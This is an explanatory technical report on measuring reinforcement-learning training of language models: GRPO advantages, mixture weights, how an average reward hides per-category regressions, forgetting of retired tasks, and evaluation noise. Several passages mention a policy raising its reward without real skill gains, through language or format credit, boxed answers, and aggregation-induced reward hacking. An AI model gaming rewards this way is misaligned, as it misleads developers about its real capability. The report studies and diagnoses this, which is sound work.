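# Per-category evaluation of reinforcement learning training dynamics in language models

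## How reinforcement learning on language models works and is measured

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers a large number of prompts, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually track the average reward over all prompts, which can rise while the model gets worse at some of them. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at the company Gnani.AI. Between steps 10 and 40 of a run on a model for English and eight Indian languages, the average reward on validation prompts rose from 0.508 to 0.719. Over the same run, the model's score on XQuAD-Indic, a test of questions about passages in Indian languages, fell from 36.5 to 17.2 out of 100.

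In a companion paper, *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*, Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall mainly to a change of language. The model answered 8.7% of these questions in English before the run and 91.7% after it. The training mixture contained no questions of this kind. The result comes from a single run by a company on its own model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

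### One training step

Each step begins with a batch of prompts that the developers draw from several sources. A source's mixture weight is its share of the batch. The run above used four sources: maths problems, requests for output in a strict machine-readable format, office tasks that need software tools, and multiple-choice questions. A sibling run from the same starting model added instructions in Indian languages. Its pool of 15,300 prompts was 40.5% maths, 20.8% Indian-language instructions, 12.6% formatted output, 11.8% office tasks and 4.5% multiple choice. Another 9.9% were English prompts, included so that the model would not start answering English speakers in Hindi.

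Next the model generates answers. The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. It samples randomly from those probabilities one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Each complete answer is called a rollout, and if the task involves tools, the rollout includes the whole sequence of actions. Raj and colleagues drew 16 rollouts per prompt in the main run and eight in the sibling run.

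A grader then gives every rollout a number, the reward, and the algorithm changes the model's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the change to a product of two quantities:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The factor $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was. A positive value makes the answer more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and zero leaves the weights unchanged. The updated policy then produces the rollouts for the next batch. The policy learns only from answers it has produced, so a good answer that never appears in the rollouts cannot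 gain probability directly.

### Verifiable rewards and reward models

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. For maths, the program usually applies a simple rule like the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A program can also give partial credit, as in the sibling run at Gnani.AI, where the reward for following instructions was the fraction of the prompt's constraints that the answer met. According to the introduction in *RLHF Book Full Text*, the public text of Lambert's book, his group coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in the autumn of 2024 in its work on the Tülu 3 models.

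Tone, helpfulness and many other qualities have no automatic checker. For these, developers collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and train a language model to predict their preferences. This reward model can then score any text. However, it only approximates human judgement, so a policy optimized heavily against it may produce answers that score well but that people do not prefer.

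Many rewards are sums. The sibling run scored its Indian-language prompts with

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}}$$

where $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of the answer's words in the right script and $R_{\text{rep}}$ a penalty for repetition. A sum of this sort can go up through any of its parts, which makes the total harder to interpret than a plain right-or-wrong reward.

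### The advantage in GRPO

The raw reward would make a poor $\Psi$. A reward of 1 on a prompt that the policy always gets right carries no information, while the same reward on a prompt that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the work in this field uses in some variant, therefore compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

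$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and this advantage takes the place of $\Psi$ for every token in the rollout.

In a group of eight rollouts where two are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the advantage estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead of eight under the square root gives +1.62 and −0.54.

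With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the fraction $q$ of correct rollouts (*Token Hidden Reward*, 2025). A correct rollout gets $+\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. In a group of eight rollouts, a single success gets +2.65, while seven successes get +0.38 each. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts agree. A variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division for that reason, but this weakens the signal from a rare success on a hard prompt.

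When all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator and the standard deviation are zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the advantages are defined and equal zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the policy update at that step, and this report calls it a zero-gradient prompt. Many training programs discard such prompts and draw replacements, so the mixture of prompts that drives the updates can differ from the one the developers specified.

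Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multi-Task GRPO* that the GRPO objective can be zero both when the policy fails completely on a category and when it succeeds perfectly. The training loss is therefore useless for comparing categories, so they use the reward instead.

### How far the policy has moved, and how varied its answers are

GRPO in its standard form has a brake. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the run, the reference model, and subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

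$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the policy gives every answer the same probability as the reference model does, and it grows as the policy favours answers to which the reference model gives low probability. The penalty is applied only to prompts in the training batch, so it limits change on other kinds of prompts only indirectly. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. Even then, the divergence is still useful for measuring how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

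Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. At each position it is $-\sum p \log p$, and training logs usually give the average over all positions. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when the split is 99 to 1. When entropy falls sharply, the rollouts for a prompt become nearly identical. This hurts GRPO in particular, because identical answers get identical rewards, which makes their advantages zero.

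The standard accuracy measure is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. A single sample per problem gives a rough estimate, so evaluators draw many and take the average: *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) used 64 rollouts on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The companion measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If $c$ of $n$ samples were correct, the usual estimate is

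$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For the group above, with two correct out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79.

Two categories can have the same pass@1 but different pass@8. Suppose a policy always solves half the problems in one category and never solves the rest, while in a second category it solves every problem half the time. Pass@1 is 0.5 in both, but pass@8 is 0.5 in the first and above 0.99 in the second. In the second category, reinforcement learning can use correct answers to every problem.

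### What counts as a category

A category is any group of prompts whose results developers report separately. Researchers also use "task", "domain" and "environment", often for the same thing. Developers most often group prompts by subject. For example, Ramesh and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of competition maths, abstract pattern puzzles and science questions. In another experiment, they divided three puzzles into easy, medium and hard versions, making nine categories.

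Results should be separated by language even when the subject stays the same. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) translated a set of maths problems into Chinese and found that the model drifted back to reasoning in English unless the reward required Chinese. Even when only correct answers in Chinese earned a reward of 1, the model did consistently worse than its counterpart trained in English. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that adherence to the requested language fell to 8.7% when the reward covered correctness alone, against 99.8% under a procedure that also rewarded the language. This makes it seem less likely that the Gnani.AI result was an accident of one run.

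Evaluations can also group questions by system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of the user's message, so the same questions under two system prompts form two categories. Small differences in wording can affect the results. In a diagnostic by Raj and colleagues, instructions that named Hindi produced Hindi script 38.4% of the time at first and 90.5% after 20 training steps, while the rate stayed near zero for instructions that only implied the language.

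Categories can also follow the source of the reward, since a program that checks a data format and a model that judges maths answers use different scales and miss different errors. They can also follow the aspect of quality being rated. *MENLO* (2025) trained a small model to rate answers in 47 languages on four aspects of quality. Joint training improved its ratings on three of them, by as much as 5.7 points, but caused regressions on the fourth, the accuracy of local facts, even though the training mixture included it. These divisions overlap, since a single prompt can be a hard maths problem written in Hindi and graded by a program.

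### Three curves

People who follow a run look at three kinds of curve, and the main Gnani.AI run has all three.

| Measure | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training reward | 0.333 (steps 1–8) | 0.698 (steps 24–49) |
| Reward on validation prompts | 0.508 (step 10) | 0.719 (step 40) |
| MATH, competition maths in English | 48.7 (before the run) | 84.8 (step 40) |
| XQuAD-English, F1 | 67.2 (before the run) | 78.9 (step 40) |
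| XQuAD-Indic, F1 | 36.5 (before the run) | 17.2 (step 40) |

(F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer.)

Training reward is the average reward over the rollouts that the run uses for learning. It requires no extra computation and is available at every step, and a sudden break in it is often the earliest sign of trouble. A steady rise shows that the policy is earning more of what the grader rewards on its training prompts. But the prompts differ from step to step, and a change in their mixture moves the curve even when the policy stays the same. Reward can also rise without an improvement in skill. In one phase of the experiment in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, the reward added credit for the right language to credit for the right answer. Among wrong answers that still received some reward, language quality rose to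 nearly 100% while accuracy stayed low, and these answers accounted for between 44% and 82% of all the reward.

Measuring reward on held-out prompts from the same categories removes part of this uncertainty. The best version is a probe set, a fixed set of prompts that is never used in training and that the developers score at every checkpoint (saved copy of the model). Because the prompts stay the same, a change in reward reflects the policy or the randomness of sampling, and a gain shows that the policy has learned more than the answers to its training prompts. However, the held-out prompts are scored by the same grader, with the same faults. None of the four graders at Gnani.AI scored which language the model used, so neither reward curve could directly show the switch to English.

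Outside benchmarks use their own prompts and graders, and can reveal changes in skills that the reward did not cover. Because they are expensive to run, developers often run them only at the start and end of training, which gives little information about when a change occurred. Benchmarks also measure the form of an answer along with its content. The MATH grader, for example, looks for a final answer inside a box. The share of answers with a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6% over the run, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. By the paper's breakdown, about 95% of the gain in MATH score was associated with the increase in boxed answers. Some of the unboxed answers may have been wrong anyway, and nobody regraded them, so it is unclear how much the model's mathematics improved.

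Benchmark scores are also comparable only to the extent that the evaluation conditions match. The same Gnani.AI checkpoint scored 28.7, 33.1 and 63.9 in three separate evaluations on one Indian-language test, and the team could not explain the spread. An earlier version of the team's analysis showed a 40-point gain on AIME 2025 because it compared the final model with the wrong starting checkpoint. The actual gain was 1.5 points. Nearly all the baseline scores had matched, and only the file path in the evaluation record revealed the error.

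## How an average reward can rise while a category gets worse

The average reward over a batch is a weighted sum. If category $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the rollouts, and those rollouts earn $r_k$ on average, then

$$\bar R = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where the shares add up to 1. Each category moves the average in proportion to its share, so a small gain in a large category can outweigh a large fall in a small one.

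Take a hypothetical run with 60% maths, 30% code and 10% refusals (prompts that the model should decline to answer).

| Category | Weight | Reward before | Reward after | Effect on the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.072 |
| Code | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.015 |
| Refusals | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.020 |
| Average | | 0.555 | 0.622 | +0.067 |

The model now mishandles three in ten refusal prompts, up from one in ten, yet the average reward has risen by 0.067. The refusal score would have had to fall from 0.90 to 0.03 to cancel the gains in the other categories.

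Training maximizes this same average, so the problem affects the model's updates as well as how people read the reward curve. With these weights, an update that lowers the refusal reward by 0.20 still raises the average if it raises the maths reward by more than about 0.033. Ramesh and colleagues object to the average as a training objective because strong gains on some tasks can compensate for poor results on others, and the objective does not limit the gap between them.

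Shares in real runs can be smaller than 10%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, reports a main-run mixture of 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% context following. At a weight of 3%, a fall of 0.20 in context following lowers the average by 0.006, which a rise of 0.01 in coding more than offsets. A category outside the mixture, such as the Indian-language reading questions at Gnani.AI, has a weight of zero, so its reward can fall to zero without directly affecting the average.

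### When the weights change as well

The weights in the first example stayed fixed. Now suppose that the mixture shifts during a run from 50% easy and 50% hard to 20% easy and 80% hard, while the average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.85 in the easy category and from 0.20 to 0.30 in the hard one. The overall average still falls, from $0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.50$ to $0.2 \times 0.85 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.41$.

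To separate the two causes, write $w_k$ and $r_k$ for the old values and $w'_k$ and $r'_k$ for the new ones. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k w_k r'_k$ in the difference between the two averages gives an exact decomposition:

$$\Delta \bar R = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,(r'_k - r_k)}_{\text{change in reward}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,r'_k}_{\text{change in mixture}}$$

In the example, the reward term is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = +0.075$, and the mixture term is $-0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = -0.165$. They add up to the observed change of −0.09. The policy improved, and the average reward fell only because the mixture became harder.

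The size of each term depends on the choice of weights. Weighting the changes in reward by the new shares and the changes in share by the old rewards is equally valid, and gives +0.09 and −0.18. The total is the same, and so are the signs here, but two teams that split the same run differently will report different figures for the terms. Even a positive reward term can contain a regression, so the individual products matter as much as their sum. This happens in the first example, where the reward term is +0.067 and the mixture term is zero.

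The reversal in the second example is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The worse case for a training run is the same example with the start and end swapped. Average reward falls from 0.85 to 0.80 in the first category and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, but the first category's share of the mixture grows from 20% to 50%, so the overall average rises from 0.41 to 0.50.

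The decomposition can only separate groups that somebody has labelled. In medical imaging, the problem of unlabelled groups is called hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. A language model's training log may likewise show a steady 60% share of maths while the problems shift from algebra to geometry, or from short to long.

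### Why the weights drift when nobody changes them

The mixture term can be nonzero even if the developer never edits the mixture, because several routine parts of the training software change each category's share.

One of them is the filter for zero-gradient prompts. If it discards a fraction $z_k$ of the prompts in category $k$, the share that remains is

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k\,(1 - z_k)}{\sum_j w_j\,(1 - z_j)}$$

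Two categories with equal weights and zero-gradient rates of 60% and 20% end up with one third and two thirds of the batch. These shares keep changing because the rates change as the policy learns. Ramesh and colleagues measured this on a mixture of arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and abstract pattern puzzles. The pattern puzzles had a much higher zero-gradient rate than the logic puzzles, and their share of the batch was far below their intended weight. The team's sampler sets a quota for each category and keeps drawing prompts until it has enough usable ones or reaches a limit on redrawing.

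A cruder correction is to oversupply the category that loses prompts. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and ordinary user requests together. Roughly half of the maths samples in each batch gave no usable signal, so the team supplied 100,000 maths prompts and 50,000 user requests. This fixed ratio is right only while about half of the maths prompts drop out.

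Filtering also changes what $r_k$ measures. If the policy always solves half of a category's prompts and solves each of the others half the time, its mean reward is 0.75 over all rollouts but 0.5 over the groups that survive the filter. If it then learns to always solve half of the remaining prompts, the mean over all rollouts rises to 0.875, while the mean over surviving groups stays at 0.5. A log computed after filtering would show no progress, so it matters whether the software takes the average before or after the filter.

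Some recipes permanently retire problems that the policy can already solve, to avoid spending computation on them. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for example, tracks pass rates and drops any prompt that reaches 0.9. As the policy improves, the remaining pool gets harder, which pushes the average reward down. Categories that the policy learns quickly also come to make up a smaller share of the pool.

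Adaptive samplers change the mixture of prompts in response to results during training. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared three such methods with a fixed, equal mixture of maths, logic and science prompts, using 12 matched random seeds. The logged proportions did change under the adaptive methods. Final scores averaged 49.00 for the fixed mixture and between 49.16 and 49.61 for the adaptive ones, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero. Training-reward curves from runs like these are not comparable, because a gap between them may come entirely from the difference in prompts. For example, a sampler that favours weak categories tends to make its own curve look worse.

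In systems that generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, sources with short rollouts would also fill the batch if the trainer took whatever finished first. Across 25 data sources that *MiMo-V2.6* profiled, mean rollout duration varied by a factor of 66. Xiaomi's scheduler therefore sets a target for each source. To retain $B$ groups of rollouts from a source whose groups pass the filter at rate $a$, it must generate about $B/a$ groups, and the number it must run at once grows with $B/a$ times the duration. If targets and acceptance rates are equal, a source whose rollouts last 66 times as long needs 66 times as many in progress.

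A batch can contain the correct share of each source and still be unrepresentative. Within the slow sources, shorter rollouts finish first, so the first batch after a start contained too many of them even though every source had met its target. The team dealt with this by reusing complete groups of stored rollouts from the slow sources in the first collection step. The first points on the curves after a restart are suspect in every category with slow tasks.

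Hong, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality*, measured the drift in a 50-iteration run on Step3.7, a model with 196 billion parameters. The run mixed three workloads: multi-turn agent tasks, problems with verifiable rewards, and prompts that a reward model scores. They compared two routers, the programs that decide when and on which server each request runs.

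| Workload | Target share | Consumed, standard router | Consumed, the team's router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent tasks | 48.6% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Verifiable rewards | 33.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Reward-model prompts | 18.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |

With the standard router, the share of problems with verifiable rewards fell by 3.7 percentage points. This may be because they had by far the longest answers in the team's trace, with a median of about 47,600 tokens against 7,300 for the reward-model prompts. With the new router, their share recovered, but the share of agent tasks fell by 2.7 points. Drift of this size is modest. If mean rewards in two workloads differ by 0.5, moving 4% of the batch from one to the other changes the average by 0.02. But a team looking for gains of one or two points between neighbouring checkpoints could easily mistake that change for learning. The measured shares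 are totals for the whole run, and those in a single iteration may have drifted further.

The drift doesn't harm measurement if the software records each category's rollout count and rewards at every step. Anyone can then recompute the average with fixed category weights. A probe set achieves the same thing more directly.

### Rewards on different scales

Taking a weighted average also assumes that a point of reward means the same thing in every category. Verifiable rewards usually run from 0 to 1, whereas a reward model can produce scores on any scale. Suppose a maths category falls from 0.60 to 0.40, while a chat category rises from 3.5 to 4.0 on a reward model with a range of 0 to 10. With equal weights, the raw average rises from 2.05 to 2.20. If the chat scores are divided by ten, the average falls from 0.475 to 0.40, so the direction of the change here depends on the units.

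*Manifold Bandits* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training prompts, recommends rescaling every signal to between 0 and 1 where its bounds are known, by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. Otherwise the sampler may select some prompts more often only because their rewards are numerically larger. Rescaling makes the average less arbitrary, but a gain of 0.05 in a preference score may still not be equivalent to a gain of 0.05 in maths accuracy. A reward model's scores may also span only a narrow part of their nominal range, in which case its category will hardly move the rescaled average.

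The same difficulty arises when a developer picks a checkpoint by its average score. Lanchantin and colleagues chose theirs by averaging the maths reward on one validation set with a reward model's length-normalized score on another. The score that varies more between checkpoints will dominate such a choice, whether or not it matters more to users.

Differences in reward scale between categories affect the GRPO policy update less than they affect the average reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any constant scale factor. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so a category with rewards ten times as large gets advantages ten times as large.

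Reward scales can also differ within a category. For some coding tasks, *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the test result by two other scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the model worked. The mean reward is therefore a pass rate only on the coding tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. Moving tasks from one scheme to the other would shift the coding curve even if the policy did not change.

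Adding up several rewards for a single answer loses information in a similar way. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "profile aliasing" for answers with different strengths that receive the same total. If correctness and format each count for half, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both earn 0.5, and the training algorithm treats them alike. Splitting the results by category does not help, because both may be answers to the same prompt, so the developer has to log each component separately.

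### Scoring tasks after they leave training

Retired tasks are the extreme case of a changing mixture because their weight drops to zero, so the training reward no longer reflects performance on them. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored retired tasks again. The team, from Snowflake and three universities, trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix bugs in software repositories. The 7,500 training tasks came from three public corpora, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. A rollout earned 1 if its repair passed the tests, 0 if it did not, and −1 if it broke off because of malformed or truncated output.

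A task left the pool for good the first time that all eight rollouts in a group solved it. The team drew from all three corpora as one pool and used every remaining task once per pass, since separate pools would have run down at different rates and shifted the mixture. That precaution did nothing about difficulty, however. As solved tasks left, the mean reward on the live ones fell for reasons unrelated to the quality of the policy. The team therefore plotted an adjusted figure:

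$$\tilde r = \frac{m + (D - m)\,\bar r}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the original number of tasks, $m$ is the number retired so far, and $\bar r$ is the mean reward on live tasks. This is the same weighted average, with retired and live tasks as the two categories and the reward on retired tasks assumed to be 1.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the measures diverged after step 250. The last row shows SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports that the team used for validation.

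| Measure | Step 250 | Step 450 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks retired | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Mean reward on live tasks | 0.437 | 0.258 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.636 | 0.614 |
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 64.2% | 55.6% |

The benchmark score fell by 13.4% in relative terms, while the adjusted reward fell by only 3.4%. At step 450, 0.480 of the adjusted reward of 0.614 came from retired tasks and was not measured. The mean reward on live tasks fell steeply, but it would have fallen somewhat even if the policy had forgotten nothing.

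Liu and colleagues considered two ways the assumed score of 1 could be wrong. First, tasks might have retired by luck. A policy that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row ($0.8^8$), and one that solves it 90% of the time has a 43% chance. Retired tasks should then score well below 1 at any point after retirement. Second, the policy might have mastered the tasks and later lost the ability to solve them, in which case they should score close to 1 soon after retirement and lower later on.

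To tell these apart, the team sampled 300 tasks per corpus from those that had retired by step 350 and ran four rollouts on each with the step-350 weights. It then repeated the test on the same 900 tasks with the step-500 weights.

| Corpus | Mean reward, step 350 | Mean reward, step 500 | Solved in all four rollouts, step 350 | Solved in all four rollouts, step 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
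| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 86.7% | 69.7% |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 91.7% | 75.0% |

At step 350 the sampled retired tasks scored about 0.95, too high for luck to have played much part. By step 500 their scores had fallen 10 to 12 points in every corpus, and the share solved in all four rollouts had fallen about 17 points. The training reward could not reflect this decline because it covered only live tasks. If the team had used these measured scores instead of the assumed 1, the adjusted reward would have been about 0.02 lower at step 350 and about 0.07 lower at step 500, provided that the sample is typical of all tasks retired by then.

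Part of the drop in reward came from early exits, which are rollouts that ended in malformed or truncated output. On R2E-Gym, they rose from 3 to 28 per 1,200 rollouts, and the other two corpora followed the same pattern. An early exit lowers the reward by one point if the rollout would have failed anyway and by two if it would have succeeded, so the 25 additional exits account for between 0.02 and 0.04 of the fall of 0.10. Most of the decline must therefore have come from complete attempts that did not fix the bug.

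Some live tasks were also scored at step 350 and earned 0.426 on R2E-Gym and 0.299 on SWE-rebench V2, so the test does not give high scores to everything. According to the paper, however, the live tasks are not a matched control, because retirement removes easy tasks and leaves hard ones. The gap between 0.95 and 0.43 mostly reflects this selection. Without a control group of equally easy tasks that stayed in training, it is not possible to establish how much of the loss continued training on the retired tasks would have prevented.

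Retiring tasks did not clearly lower the 9-billion model's scores on them. In a run with the same tasks, settings and retirement rule, this model had retired 41% of the pool by step 350, compared with 44% for the smaller model. From then until step 500, its scores on its retired tasks changed by between −0.003 and −0.013, within 1.4 standard errors of zero. The paper suggests that the smaller model may lack the capacity to retain a growing set of solved tasks while it works on the rest. The comparison used only one run of each size, so chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

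## Choosing categories and telling a real change from noise

*Arctic-SWE* detected the forgetting only because it scored retired tasks as a separate group. An average over each corpus would have mixed them with tasks still in training. The choice of categories determines which regressions an evaluation can detect. It also affects how reliable each result is, because dividing the prompts more finely leaves fewer in each group.

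### Ways to divide the prompts

| Division | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Loss of one skill while another improves | A shift between easy and hard problems within the subject |
| Difficulty under the starting model | Gains limited to problems that the model could already sometimes solve | Which skill changed |
| Language | A switch in the language of the answers, or weaker reasoning in one language | Differences in content, if each language has its own questions |
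| System prompt | Dependence on the wording of an instruction | Changes that occur under every system prompt |
| Reward source | A faulty grader or a change of scale | Differences between subjects that share a grader |

Grouping results by subject, the obvious first choice, can hide a change that depends on difficulty. In the experiment with nine puzzle categories, Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards zero-gradient prompts and draws replacements. At settings that favoured slowly improving tasks, their method did worse than DAPO on the easy puzzles and better on the hard ones. Splitting the results only by type of puzzle would have blended the two effects.

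Answer format can matter as much as topic when choosing categories. The Allen Institute for AI grouped the benchmarks for its Olmo 3 models into clusters such as maths, code and question answering, and tracked each cluster's average. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) reports that tasks moved to a different cluster when the team converted them from free-form answers to multiple choice. Those clusters describe models before reinforcement learning, but they suggest giving answer format its own tag.

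When the categories are languages or system prompts, the cleanest design uses the same questions in each one. If the Hindi set contains easier questions than the English set, the gap between their scores reflects both language and difficulty. With matched questions, a gap that opens during training is easier to attribute to the language or system prompt, although translation errors may still contribute.

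Crossing all the divisions leaves too few prompts in each cell. Five subjects, three levels of difficulty and nine languages make 135 cells, so a probe set of 2,000 prompts has about 15 in each. Developers who search every cell after seeing the results will almost certainly find one that seems to have collapsed. A workable compromise is to fix a few main categories before the run and use the other tags to investigate changes in them.

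### What to record

Each prompt needs its tags in the dataset, and the training software has to carry them through generation and grading into the log. At every step, the log should then give the following for each category:

- the number of rollouts, before and after any filtering
- mean reward, with each component listed separately
- mean answer length and the share of answers cut off at the length limit
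- mean entropy
- the share of zero-gradient prompts, divided into all right and all wrong

The last division separates categories the policy has nearly solved from those it still can't solve, because the two call for opposite responses. Answer length helps explain sudden falls in reward, since a policy that starts to write longer answers can lose reward by hitting the length limit. The software's default per-category records are worth checking before a run.

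Training logs are weak evidence for small categories, because a category that makes up 3% of a 512-prompt batch supplies only about 15 prompts per step. The probe set gives a steadier measurement, as long as the number of answers per prompt, sampling temperature, length limit and grader version also stay the same.

Developers should save the score of every individual answer with its prompt's identifier, because the paired tests described below do not work on category averages. Twenty categories with 200 prompts each and four answers per prompt require 16,000 answers at every checkpoint, which takes considerable compute.

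### Summary measures

With 20 curves to follow, people want a few numbers. If $s_k$ is the score in category $k$, the worst-category score is $\min_k s_k$ and the gap between best and worst is $\max_k s_k - \min_k s_k$. Ramesh and colleagues also report the average relative change per category,

$$\Delta = \frac{100\%}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_k - b_k}{b_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of categories and $b_k$ is a baseline score. Their baseline was the model trained with DAPO. To follow a single run, the starting checkpoint can serve instead.

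All three measures can improve even when one category regresses seriously. In the previous section's hypothetical run, refusals fell from 0.90 to 0.70, yet the worst-category score rose from 0.50 to 0.60, the gap narrowed from 0.40 to 0.10, and the average relative change was +3.6%. The worst-category score and the gap don't track which category has which score, and the average relative change lets gains in some categories offset losses in others. A fourth measure, the largest fall in any category since the start of the run, shows the regression as a fall of 0.20.

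Relative change also gives a lot of weight to categories with low baselines. When changes are averaged, a rise from 2% to 4% (+100%) cancels out a fall from 80% to zero (-100%). The measures can also rank the same runs differently. In the nine-category experiment, the setting with the highest score in its worst category had lower average accuracy than milder settings, while one of the mildest had the highest average relative change. A team that picks its measure after seeing the scores can therefore justify more than one choice of setting.

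### Noise from prompts and from sampled answers

Ramesh and colleagues evaluated each puzzle category on 200 prompts. If a model answers each prompt once and gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ prompts right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6.4 points either way. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Splitting a fixed number of prompts into more categories makes each category's estimate noisier. At the same accuracy, 2,000 prompts divided evenly give a standard error of 2.3 points in each of five categories, but 4.6 points in each of 20.

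Noise tends to lower the worst-category score and widen the gap between the best and worst categories. Suppose that nine categories all have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 prompts each. On average, the lowest measured score will be about 65% and the gap nearly 10 points. Which category scores worst will also change by chance from one checkpoint to the next.

The standard error has two sources. One is the choice of prompts, since another 200 prompts from the same category would be a little easier or harder. The other is the randomness in the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise and prediction noise. With $K$ answers per prompt they combine as

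$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{data}} + \frac{V_{\text{pred}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{data}}$ is the variance of the true pass rate across prompts and $V_{\text{pred}}$ is the average variance of repeated answers to one prompt. At 70% accuracy the two add up to 0.21. If they are 0.07 and 0.14, going from one answer per prompt to eight reduces the standard error on 200 prompts from 3.2 points to 2.1. No number of answers can bring it below 1.9, and only more prompts would help further.

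Repeated evaluations of one checkpoint measure only prediction noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) evaluated fixed checkpoints under three random seeds, with 32 answers per problem. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points on a set of 30 competition problems and 0.2 to 0.8 points on a set of 83, so the paper treats differences of a point or less on the smaller set as noise. These figures don't measure how much the score would change on a different set of 30 problems. If true pass rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.35, the choice of problems alone adds a standard error of 6.4 points to the score.

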